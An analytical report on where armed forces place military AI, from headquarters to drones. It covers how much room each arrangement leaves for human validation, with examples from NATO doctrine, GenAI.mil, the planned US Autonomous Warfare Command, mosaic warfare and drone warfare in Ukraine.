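# Centralised and distributed military AI: where it is placed and how much room is left for human validation

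## Levels of command and the ways armed forces use AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) at every level of command, for work that ranges from forecasting fuel demand to steering weapons. The term covers software that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, usually after learning from data. The time available to check its output varies enormously. Officers in a national headquarters who plan a division's movement with an AI tool may have hours to question its assumptions and ask a colleague for a second opinion. The operator of a drone interceptor, a small weapon that destroys attacking drones in the air, may have only seconds between the first warning and the last moment at which firing still helps. The officers therefore have time to find a mistake that could misdirect thousands of troops, while the operator has almost no time to find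 one that usually concerns a single object in the sky, which might be a friendly aircraft. When an armed force decides where to put AI, it also needs to consider who at that place can still check the output before anyone acts on it.

### The three levels of war

Most of the vocabulary for answering that question comes from military doctrine. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) distinguishes strategic, operational and tactical levels in *AJP-01*, the publication from which it derives the rest of its doctrine.

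At the strategic level, political leaders and the most senior commanders set the aims of a war and decide what forces to commit to it. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, where all member states sit, does this on the political side, and the Supreme Allied Commander Europe does it on the military side. A typical strategic decision is whether to begin a campaign. At the operational level, commanders plan campaigns, sequence operations and allocate resources that several lower commands need at once. A typical decision is which of two advancing formations gets the only available surveillance aircraft. At the tactical level, units plan and fight battles and engagements, and a typical decision is whether to fire on an approaching vehicle. Line of Sight (2026) explains that NATO's operational headquarters write plans for campaigns and major operations, while tactical headquarters write orders that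 coordinate battles and engagements.

In a NATO joint operation, the tactical level runs from the component commands, such as the headquarters in charge of all the operation's air forces, down to individual units. Software that helps an air headquarters plan strikes and software inside a single drone can both count as tactical AI, although the people who use them have very different amounts of time and information. A claim about AI "at the tactical level" is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind of software it covers.

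The borders between levels are also less firm than the scheme suggests. NATO wants to preserve them because each level shields the others from being overwhelmed and can work at its own pace, but it acknowledges that they are blurring. States may hold space and cyber capabilities at their highest political level, and the strategic level now has less time to plan and act, while close combat is as immediate as it always was. The Australian Army Research Centre goes further and treats the operational level as a product of circumstance, since military thinkers recognised only strategy and tactics when nations fielded a single army and fought battles one after another. The three levels are still useful for describing who decides what, although not every system will stay within one level.

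### Who may decide

Authority reaches a unit through the chain of command, in which each commander answers to the one above. According to the UK additions to NATO's doctrine, Britain's Chief of the Defence Staff delegates operational command of deployed forces to a joint commander, who may delegate narrower powers to a task force commander. Under *AJP-3*, NATO's doctrine for conducting operations, a commander who delegates the power to decide remains responsible, while the subordinate also becomes responsible for execution.

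Target engagement authority is the power to approve an attack. Under *AJP-3.9*, NATO's doctrine for choosing and attacking targets, a commander who holds this authority may delegate it to lower levels where the rules permit, after considering the kind of target, the risk, the weapon and the likely collateral damage. Two targets a few kilometres apart may therefore need approval from different ranks. Cyberattacks may need approval from a higher level than other attacks.

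Rules of engagement limit what any of these people may approve. They are directives, issued with political approval, that set out when and how a military may use force. In NATO operations, the North Atlantic Council approves them, and they apply together with the law of armed conflict and each nation's own law. Guidance on targets may be stricter than the law of armed conflict but never more permissive.

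Armed forces also differ in how much superiors decide in advance. Under mission command, superiors state the intent and subordinates choose how to carry it out. Under detailed command, superiors prescribe the method too. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces mission command to nineteenth-century Prussia, where distance and speed had made it impossible to run a battle from one place, and gives Russia's armed forces as the present-day example of detailed command. The paper also criticises many definitions of mission command as too weak. If superiors do all the planning and delegate only the execution, mission command is no different from detailed command, since Russian units also execute their orders locally. On this reading, only the intent should be decided centrally.

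NATO doctrine is inconsistent about what is centralised. *AJP-01* refers to centralised intent, whereas one passage in *AJP-3* refers to centralised planning. In *AJP-01*, NATO also expects command at the lower tactical level to be largely directive, so a force that says it uses mission command may use something closer to detailed command in its smallest units. This difference matters for AI because subordinates who choose their own method need information and tools to make that choice, while those who follow a prescribed method mainly need a reliable link to headquarters. Writers on command disagree about whether AI favours mission command or detailed command.

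### From detection to assessment

NATO organises planned attacks in a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives, and the staff develop targets that serve them and work out which capabilities could affect each target. The commander then approves a prioritised list, units plan and carry out the missions, and the staff assess the results. In the second phase, the operations staff carry out what NATO calls target validation, confirming that a target fits the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement, and that the sources behind it are credible. Human validation of AI output means that a person checks the output before anyone acts on it and has the power to reject it. Staff can validate a target without validating the AI output, for instance by confirming that a rocket launcher would be a lawful target without checking whether the software had correctly identified the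 object as a launcher.

For targets that move or appear unexpectedly, forces use a shorter sequence within the fifth phase. The US version in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) includes find, fix, track, target and engage, and NATO's list continues with exploit and assess. Forces can use AI at every step.

| Step | What the force does | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detects something that may be a target | Pick out vehicles, weapons or people in sensor data |
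| Fix | Establishes what it is and where it is | Combine several sources and propose an identification |
| Track | Keeps it under observation | Follow it as it moves between sensors |
| Target | Chooses a means of attack, checks restrictions and obtains approval | Rank targets, suggest weapons, warn that civilians are near |
| Engage | Carries out the attack | Guide the weapon, or select and attack without a further order |
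| Exploit | Makes use of the opportunity or information gained | Sort newly collected material |
| Assess | Judges the effect and whether to attack again | Compare images from before and after |

Formal approval happens in the "target" step, but much of what the approver knows comes from earlier steps. NATO requires positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that an object is a valid military objective, covering both what the object does and where it is. In a reservation to NATO's earlier *AJP-3.9* (2016), Italy specified that, for targets handled in this faster way, positive identification takes place in the "fix" step. If software mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher at that point, the officer who approves the attack may see only a map symbol marked "launcher".

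The time available for these steps depends on the kind of attack. NATO calls an attack deliberate when the staff have already validated the target and listed it for attack, either at a set time or when the opportunity comes. It calls an attack dynamic when the target emerges during current operations, usually the current 24-hour period. A third category, combat engagement, covers action too immediate for either process, although the law and the rules of engagement still apply. Self-defence falls outside the targeting procedures. An interceptor crew with a drone closing on it will most likely be acting in self-defence or in a combat engagement, without the boards, lists and legal reviews used in other targeting, whether or not it uses AI.

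### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that debate about military AI goes wrong when it treats AI as one thing, because a criticism of one type of system may not apply to another. The distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapon systems matters most for human validation.

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. Such systems date from the 1970s, when developers wrote elaborate decision trees by hand; newer ones learn from data. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes an early American system that planned the transport of personnel and supplies, which US forces were using by the 1990s. According to Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, strategic staffs use AI to model geopolitical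 scenarios, operational staffs use it to allocate resources and simulate plans, and tactical commanders use it to spot threats and suggest responses.

Wood and colleagues place these systems within US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making, a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Decision support works mainly on the first three stages. It turns raw data into a picture of the situation, then sets out and ranks possible courses of action. People, or weapons that people control, carry out the action.

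An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. AI's role in these weapons varies. Wood and colleagues distinguish systems that take over only for the last stretch of an attack, for example after losing contact with the operator, from systems that are autonomous throughout an engagement. They treat swarms of weapons acting together as a further case.

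A system can be autonomous without learning or being very sophisticated. Scherrenburg describes missile defences that can respond to an incoming threat automatically once every subsystem shows a green signal. He discusses them alongside rule-based programs that always give the same output for the same input, and treats them as automated decision support. But under the definition used here, even a missile defence with simple rules is an autonomous weapon system if it picks out the threat and fires without further human action.

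Software that formally only recommends can also determine the decision in practice. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* predicts that junior leaders, especially under time pressure, will tend to follow AI recommendations without scrutiny, a pattern psychologists call automation bias. Leaving the formal decision to a human still matters because it identifies someone to hold to account. The paper points out that a court can convict and punish a commander who errs, but not a robot.

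### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and researchers often sort systems by where people stand in relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. If that person does nothing, the attack proceeds, whereas inaction by a person in the loop prevents it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts after activation without anyone approving or supervising each attack. Mishra and colleagues observe that faster processing of sensor data is already forcing people to reconsider where humans belong in this scheme.

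Labels such as "in the loop" describe a person's formal role but do not show whether the check works. One officer in the loop may have an hour, the original images, a legal adviser at the next desk and a superior who will accept a refusal. Another may have four seconds, a coloured box on a screen and a button. Both satisfy a rule that a human must approve each attack, but only the first has a realistic chance of noticing that the target is a tractor and not a military vehicle. Approval records do not show this either, because an operator who accepts every recommendation may be using an excellent system or may have stopped checking.

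Labels such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" apply to particular decisions, so one system can have different labels for different decisions. A soldier who launches a weapon that searches an area for enemy radars is in the loop for the launch but out of it for the choice of radar. A commander who approves ten targets from a list compiled by software is in the loop for those ten, but perhaps nobody has looked at the thousands of sightings from which the software drew them.

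## What can be centralised or distributed

People may call a military AI system centralised because it runs in a large data centre, because only senior staff use it, or because a junior officer needs permission from above before acting on its output. In centralised deployment, an armed force runs, uses or authorises AI mainly at a few high-level points, while in distributed deployment it does so at many low-level points, such as small units, vehicles and weapons. The force decides separately where to run, use and authorise the AI, and who owns and updates the model. It can centralise one of these and distribute the rest, which changes who can check an output and what they can check.

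### Four separate choices

One choice is where to run the model, the trained core of an AI system. The model is a large set of learned numbers that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as the label "truck". It can run in a data centre that thousands of people reach over a network, or on a small computer inside a drone. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* associates large cloud-based models with headquarters, which use them to combine intelligence and plan campaigns, and onboard or "edge" AI with frontline units. If the network fails, for example through jamming, a unit that depends on the data centre loses its AI, while a unit with an onboard model keeps it but may lose contact with the people who could have checked the output.

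Where a model runs does not determine whose decisions it supports. The same model on the same server can help a general compare two campaign plans and help a corporal fill in a request for spare parts.

Authority to act can be centralised or distributed independently of where the software runs. An army could give every platoon software that proposes targets and still require a brigade commander to approve each attack. Another army could run the only copy of the software at headquarters, send the results to platoon leaders and let them decide whether to fire. The second army's computing is more centralised, but its junior leaders have more authority.

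Finally, ownership of the model and the power to change it can be centralised or distributed. A thousand drones running the same recognition model can identify objects in a thousand places, but one faulty update can give them all the same fault. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that US forces should field AI on models that units control, and should stop assuming that the best commercial models, whose learned parameters the suppliers keep private, are the only source of advantage. Units could control their models and still need a general to authorise every attack.

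The table compares an ordinary headquarters tool, centralised in every respect, with three cases that are harder to classify.

| Case | Where the model runs | Whose decision it serves | Who may authorise action | Who owns and updates the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign-planning tool in a joint headquarters | Central data centre | Senior commander | Senior commander | Central office |
| Drone with onboard recognition and centrally written rules | In each drone | Small unit | Headquarters sets the rules, the unit decides on launch | Central office or supplier |
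| GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform | Central platform | Staff of every rank | Existing chain of command | Outside suppliers, through a central office |
| Planned US Autonomous Warfare Command | Probably in many separate machines | Units that use the machines | Still open | One headquarters, with some decisions moved towards units |

### Three cases that do not fit one label

Suppose a platoon has attack drones that recognise vehicles with an onboard model. Months earlier, staff in a national headquarters ruled that the drones may attack only armoured vehicles, inside a marked area, within two hours of launch. The platoon leader decides only when to launch. The computing is fully distributed, but most of the authority is still at headquarters. If the rules let the platoon leader choose the type of target and the area, authority would be far more distributed with the same hardware.

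This arrangement also splits the human check in two. The staff who wrote the rules had time to debate whether armoured vehicles in that area were acceptable targets, but they will never see the vehicle that a drone picks out. The platoon leader is much closer to the vehicle but may have no power to change the rules, and perhaps no picture of it. Possibly nobody validates the drone's identification of the vehicle, even though the staff validated the rule.

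GenAI.mil has almost the opposite pattern, with a handful of outside companies supplying the models behind a single portal. Service members, civilian staff and contractors use it for office work and other tasks. It opened in December 2025 with one model, Google's Gemini for Government, according to *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT in August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

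Use of GenAI.mil has spread quickly. DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.2 million users in April, and CDAO reported over 1.6 million in June. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. Mazol added that only about 80,000 people in the department had used such tools when the second Trump administration began.

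*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher figure from the same week, attributed to a senior official. A platform cannot have more users in one week than it has had in total, so either the two officials were counting different things or the lower total was out of date. By either figure, more than half of the department has used the platform.

CDAO reported that by June those users had also built and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps with some independence. The platform had also handled tens of millions of prompts. No central office could read all of that, so in practice each user has to check the output, however thoroughly the central office tests the models beforehand. This may matter little while the typical task is summarising a regulation, but it will matter more if the work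 moves closer to operations. Mazol said the department would extend the most advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks.

Centralised computing can also run short. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, told the same September conference that the lack of computing capacity "scares me" and that the department needed models sized for each job, Harper reported. A shortage gives a central office a reason to decide which users and tasks get the largest models, even if it does not want to supervise users' decisions.

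The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would centralise an organisation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a way to speed up the adoption of drones and other robotic systems across the US armed forces. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the country's twelfth combatant command. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services, either in one region or for one kind of task. The new command would also have "service-like authorities", which presumably means some of the Army's or Navy's powers to buy equipment and develop personnel.

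Hegseth's plan also moves some power away from the centre. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a preparatory team, Project Agincourt, will test a way of buying equipment that links operators directly with entrepreneurs and brings decisions and money closer to frontline units. Each service will set up its own component under the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). One four-star headquarters would thus oversee the effort, while smaller organisations would make many of the choices about what to buy and how to adapt it.

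The command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November in which the team's leaders set out its timetable. They want to discuss the proposed powers with Congress by the end of December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, although, according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. The timetable does not determine whether a drone operator, a company commander or a general will approve an attack, and having a single headquarters buy every drone in the US armed forces would not necessarily change who does.

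### Distribution and autonomy

Distribution concerns the number and level of the points where a force runs, uses or authorises AI, whereas autonomy concerns what a system does without further human action. The two are easy to confuse because drones are often both distributed and autonomous.

Where military AI is placed and how much room it leaves for human validation vary independently. A national air-defence centre whose software fired at incoming missiles without waiting for approval would be centralised and autonomous. GenAI.mil has distributed users, but an officer who asks it for a draft order still decides whether to issue the order. Agents complicate this example because an agent may complete many steps before its user looks at any of them.

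The word "autonomous", like "in the loop", applies to particular decisions. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (Layton, 2021) describes the US Navy's Sea Hunter, which sailed from California to Hawaii and back without a crew, using AI and its own sensors, radars and cameras to navigate. This is an example of autonomous navigation, which is different from autonomous target selection, and a single ship is hardly a distributed deployment.

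For human validation, distribution mainly affects who is close enough to check an output, while autonomy affects whether the system waits for the check. Moving AI to a small unit can therefore have opposite effects on the people there. A planning tool gives a platoon leader more information and options, but a weapon that selects its own targets may leave the leader with fewer decisions to make.

### Whether AI moves decisions up or down

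The argument that AI will centralise command starts from a trend older than AI. British officers complain about the "long screwdriver", their term for a distant superior adjusting the details of a small action. In *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (2015), Payne explains why this interference had increased. Satellite links, remote sensors and fast internet connections let senior commanders, lawyers and politicians watch tactical events. Wars had also become smaller and publics less tolerant of losses, so a single incident could matter politically. The wish to interfere was not new, since Churchill also involved himself in tactical matters, often to the dismay of his most senior general.

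AI could strengthen both the ability and the wish to centralise control. If software combines thousands of sensor reports into one apparently complete picture, senior leaders may feel able to direct each small action themselves. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* links this temptation to an old belief that planners can optimise a battle from the centre, and to the illusion of control, people's tendency to overestimate their influence over events. There is some evidence that digital tools already have this effect, as the French Army has observed that centralising tools and bureaucracy can slow or discourage subordinates' initiative.

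The best objection is that a general with live video from two hundred platoons can still watch only one or two at a time. For this reason, Payne doubts that micromanagement was ever as common as the complaints suggest. We think the objection is weaker now than it was in 2015. Software that sorts the two hundred feeds and flags the three most worrying platoons relieves the shortage of attention that used to protect junior commanders from micromanagement. The general would then intervene based on a filtered summary, knowing less about the local situation than the platoon leader and perhaps unable to notice what the filter left out.

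Superiors can also centralise decisions without intervening, because a subordinate who expects to be watched may choose the action that is easiest to defend. Payne suspects that this self-policing explains many of the complaints.

Some people expect AI to decentralise command because it removes a practical reason for keeping decisions at headquarters, which is that the analysts and planners sit there. A captain has no planning staff, sees only part of the battlefield and may lose contact with headquarters when guidance is most needed. Onboard AI could interpret sensor data and suggest options, so the captain could act within the superior's intent without waiting for instructions.

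A captain with a planning tool may not be doing the planning. If fifty captains under time pressure accept whatever the same model recommends, the people who trained the model have shaped all fifty decisions. The force would still be organised for mission command, with fifty local decision-makers, but little local judgement would remain.

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* tries to avoid choosing between centralisation and distribution by treating centralisation as a matter of degree that commanders should adjust during an operation. For example, they could hold control tightly at the start, release it as the fighting becomes more complex and take it back to coordinate a decisive attack. Headquarters would monitor the operation through a continuous flow of information and step in only when necessary.

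This advice is sensible, but it does not predict which way AI will shift command in practice. It also depends on a communications link that may not be available, and without it senior leaders cannot watch or take back control. When the link works, they can watch and are still tempted to interfere. The paper acknowledges that established structures and habits are obstacles, and it relies on training and mutual trust to overcome them.

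Payne also expects decisions to move down the chain of command, but because the local decision-maker will be a machine. Contact with superiors slows action, distorts messages and gives the enemy communications to attack, so a weapon that decides locally has an advantage. If the enemy has such weapons, a force that pauses for guidance may lose. Commanders would then have to express their intent in advance, through the goals and rules they give the machine.

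Payne objects that people often discover what they want, and how much they will sacrifice for it, only as events unfold. A commander may never have decided whether a machine should let one friendly soldier die or kill two people who are probably civilians. A human subordinate can at least guess what the commander would say. The strongest reply to Payne's prediction is that many decisions are not that fast, and the essay accepts that it is sometimes better to pause and lose a robot than to kill the wrong people. Payne's argument is most convincing for engagements that last seconds and much less so for a strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow.

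Nichols is more optimistic that machines can act on a commander's intent. The evidence is a home project, very different from combat, in which dozens of agents look for underpriced computer hardware. Nichols also cites tests by the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research that should make commanders cautious. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Success at a hard task therefore does not guarantee success at an easy one. Nichols proposes certifying agents task by task and holding human commanders responsible for every risk.

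### Mosaic warfare

The most developed proposal for distributing forces with the help of AI is in *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a US policy research institute. The name comes from a concept of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. A force would have many smaller units, some crewed and some autonomous, instead of a few expensive, self-contained ones, and would combine them differently for each task, like tiles in a mosaic.

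DARPA gives the example of four F-16 fighters facing four enemy jets. A commander could send four cheap drones ahead of the F-16s, each with a different weapon or sensor, and position them as a football coach positions players. The enemy would have more aircraft to worry about and less idea of what each one could do.

The Hudson Institute summarises the method as human command with AI-enabled machine control. A commander decides what to do, and software helps work out which units could do it and coordinates them. The command structure adapts to the available communications, so a junior commander who has lost contact with headquarters could still organise the units they can contact.

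Much of the argument depends on the value of having options. According to an account published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), the side that can carry out more, and more varied, courses of action is more likely to present its opponent with problems that have no good answer. Eight different units can form 255 groups, and sixteen can form 65,535, even without considering where or when to send them. Most of these groups would be useless, but a human staff could not examine them all to find the good ones.

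The main weakness for human validation is that the commander sees only three of the thousands of plans the software considered. Choosing among the three is a real choice, but the commander cannot know whether the software was right to discard the others. Command remains human only to the extent that the commander can question how the software produced the three. Under the proposal, a force also gives up some efficiency by keeping its options open.

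According to the defence publication War on the Rocks, the US Marine Corps already combines units for particular missions, and mosaic warfare would add speed and complexity. Speed makes it harder for allies to settle who has authority. For example, software might pair one country's drone with another country's missile launcher when only one of the two governments permits the attack. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare* lists such conflicts between national rules of engagement as an open question, along with what determines an autonomous system's nationality.

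### Chinese thinking about AI and central command

Many comparisons with China assume that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) will use AI to tighten central control, while Western forces will use it to help junior leaders. The premises are that the Communist Party wants close control of the military, that armed forces adapt new technology to their existing habits, and that centralised forces respond more slowly when plans fail. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* reaches a more cautious version of this conclusion, that US and Chinese efforts may end in parity but differences over mission command could give the United States an advantage.

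Chinese writing offers some support for the first part of the story. The PLA calls warfare built around AI "intelligentized" warfare, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that President Xi Jinping has urged the PLA to speed up the transition to it. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* finds that PLA researchers regard AI for battlefield command, a "battle brain", as the next major step, though a distant one. Layton, drawing on a 2020 Pentagon report, describes Chinese work on automating command systems and predicting how operations will develop.

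However, a battle brain need not centralise authority. Software at headquarters could send its analysis to many small units and let them decide what to do. *China's Command Revolution* makes the strongest case against a simple contrast between centralised and distributed systems. It argues that the PLA's system can be centrally controlled and still, within limits, allow more initiative and decentralised fighting. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* reports that some recent Chinese military thinkers also favour more local initiative, supported by new technology.

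The evidence is too thin to say which tendency will prevail. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) surveys 52 articles from media outlets affiliated with the Communist Party. These show what Chinese writers envisage, but much less about what units do. NBR considers it impossible to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI, because outsiders lack reliable access to information. The American half of the contrast is also doubtful, because the United States has put more than half of its defence personnel on one central AI platform and plans a single headquarters for autonomous warfare, while also promising to move decisions closer to the front.

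## Why AI is moved into small units and weapons

Armed forces are moving AI towards the front mainly because of practical problems there, whatever their theory of command. Enemies jam radios, distant servers respond slowly, and a crew under attack may have only seconds to act. Tactical pushdown is the movement of AI, and often of the decisions it supports, from headquarters to small units and weapons. Some of these problems only require a unit to process data close to the sensor, for instance by turning an hour of video into a short list of sightings. Others require the model itself to run in the unit or the weapon. People often treat either need as a reason to let the small unit or the weapon decide what to attack, which is a much bigger step.

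### What each cause requires

A remotely controlled drone needs a continuous radio link for almost everything it does. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, describes this link as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Jamming, hills, distance or the curvature of the Earth can break the link, and most drones then crash or drift off course.

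A drone that has to keep going without a link to its operator needs a model on board, but a person can still choose its target. The operator flies the drone to the area and picks out a vehicle, and onboard software steers the last stretch even if the link fails. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that Ukrainian crews were working roughly like this in June 2026: they still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and guided the final approach. Once the link is gone, the operator can no longer call off the attack, even if a civilian walks up to the vehicle. The drone has to choose a target itself only if commanders want it to find a new one after losing contact.

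Jamming of satellite navigation is easier to deal with. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia's Geran attack drones can navigate by stored images of the terrain. This kind of navigation requires only local data processing.

Delay matters even when the link works. In Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI*, Bala Selvam says the Hawaii headquarters of US Indo-Pacific Command is 9,000 miles from the command's second-largest data centre. Light takes about a twentieth of a second to cover that distance, so a round trip takes at least a tenth of a second. An officer reading a report wouldn't notice the delay, but an object flying at 100 metres per second moves ten metres in that time, so the software that steers an interceptor has to run on the interceptor or very near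 it. For most other work, indirect routing is probably a bigger problem than distance. Selvam complained that data often went back to Tampa or Washington for analysis before it reached troops in the Pacific. A server in the region would fix much of that without changing who makes the decisions.

Limited bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, usually requires only local processing. A video feed may need a few million bits per second, while a message giving an object's type, position and time needs perhaps a couple of thousand bits. *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (Pearson, Jolley and Evans, 2018) already listed limited computing and a crowded, contested radio spectrum among the open research questions for British tactical AI. Sending less data also makes a unit harder for the enemy to detect. However, an officer at headquarters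 who receives only the short message cannot check the video to see whether a tractor has been mislabelled as a launcher.

Short engagements can require decisions to be made locally. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post argues that a drone that detects a target cannot always wait for headquarters, and that an interceptor facing a swarm cannot refer every choice to a command centre. Both points are convincing, although they only rule out relying on approval from a distant headquarters. A crew member beside the launcher may still be able to approve a shot if there are twenty seconds to decide, but if there are only two, the machine probably has to act by itself, within limits that people set before switching it on.

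Militaries also move AI into small units and weapons because they have too few operators for the number of machines. A strike by one first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, typically takes three to six people. CSIS lists a pilot, someone who watches sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. If it flew 200,000 such missions a month, it would have to fill 20,000 to 40,000 crew positions a day, though with fewer people than that, because one crew can fly several missions.

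Onboard software that flies the drone and follows the target could relieve the pilot and the sensor operator while the commander still makes the decision. The shortage of personnel is therefore a reason to run models on the drone, at least at first. Once each commander has twenty drones waiting for approval, that role becomes the bottleneck, and the force will be tempted to automate it as well. The force can also train more people. Vincent reported that the November memo on the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command set 4 December as the date for directing the services on career fields in robotics.

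Small, cheap computers have made local AI practical, though they do not make it necessary. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) compares data-centre processors, which can draw 300 to 380 watts or more each, with small computers that draw 5 to 25 watts. A one-kilogram drone battery might store 200 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt computer for 20 hours but a 350-watt processor for only about 34 minutes, ignoring the power used by the motors. Prices have also fallen. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) lists the cheapest targeting module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, at US$150. At that price, modules for a million drones would cost $150 million.

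### What changes when a model runs on a device

*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) lists the advantages of onboard, or edge, AI as real-time decisions, better privacy, lower bandwidth needs and the ability to work offline. The disadvantages come from being isolated from the network and running on a small computer.

The model usually has to be smaller. Developers can compress a large model, for example by storing its learned numbers less precisely, or train a small one from the start. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) presents a military language model with about 20 billion learned numbers that can run without a network connection. At four bits per number it would occupy about 10 gigabytes, which is better suited to a good laptop than a cheap drone. Its developers report that it matches GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, on military tasks, but this result comes from their benchmarks, not from use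 in the field. They were still preparing tests of how often the model deflects requests instead of resolving them, and were also studying models with as few as half a billion learned numbers. The gap in ability between small and large models is shrinking, but a narrow recognition model in a drone still cannot do what a large general model does. It may sort vehicles into types quite well but have no way to represent the possibility that one of them is carrying wounded people.

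An isolated model also has less context, because it has only the data from its own sensors and whatever was loaded before departure. A drone that lost its link ten minutes ago will not receive word that a friendly patrol has since entered the area. Units with some connection have the same problem, because models at the edge are only as good as the data they can take in, according to soldiers and companies working on the problem who are cited in the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*.

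Updates to military AI arrive after the enemy has adapted. West, Keene and colleagues report in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability* that in 2022 Russian forces adopted new camouflage and decoys that confused the recognition software in Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. Ukrainian soldiers and volunteer technicians elsewhere retrained the model on new images and patched the drones within days. West and colleagues want updates within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation, and until an update arrives, operators may not know that the model has stopped working well. Private arrangements between units and technicians also carry a risk, because units can end up with different versions of the same system. Who should control such updates is a question for the governance of the whole force.

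Finally, the device may be unable to report what it did. A server can store each input, the model's version and its output, but a drone without a link can store this data only on board, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys them.

These limits are less severe if the device is offline only some of the time. *Edge Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2026) recommends edge AI as a complement to large cloud models, with devices and servers sharing the work. A military unit could do the same, using the large model when it has a connection and the small one when it does not. But the commander should expect to rely on the small, weaker model during the heaviest jamming, which may well be when the fighting is most intense.

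### Drones, interceptors and Delta in Ukraine

AI-assisted terminal guidance, in which software steers a drone through the last part of its attack, is now widely used in Ukraine. Breaking Defense reported in March 2025 that about 0.5 percent of the drones Ukraine bought had AI guidance and that, by Bondar's estimate, the armed forces wanted at least half of that year's purchases to have it. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates large-scale use on short-range FPV drones to 2025 and on medium-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. By August 2026, according to The Strategist, Ukraine was using such medium-range drones against Russian supply lines more than 100 kilometres behind the front.

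Breaking Defense described drones with AI guidance as three or four times as likely to hit as remotely controlled ones and predicted "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". The higher hit rate would account for only part of that increase. If half of all drones became three or four times as likely to hit and the rest stayed the same, total hits would rise to 2 to 2.5 times the old number. The rest of the increase would have to come from launching many more drones. Even a doubling of hits would explain why units want the technology.

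Soldiers value onboard AI mostly because it helps drones withstand jamming. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, described drones that complete their mission after losing contact with the operator. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (roughly, "The development can no longer be stopped", 2026), an October interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, also discusses why jamming may be losing its effect. The Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reports that new variants of Russia's Geran and Molniya drones also use onboard AI to recognise targets and steer themselves to them, and that Russian forces already use these variants extensively.

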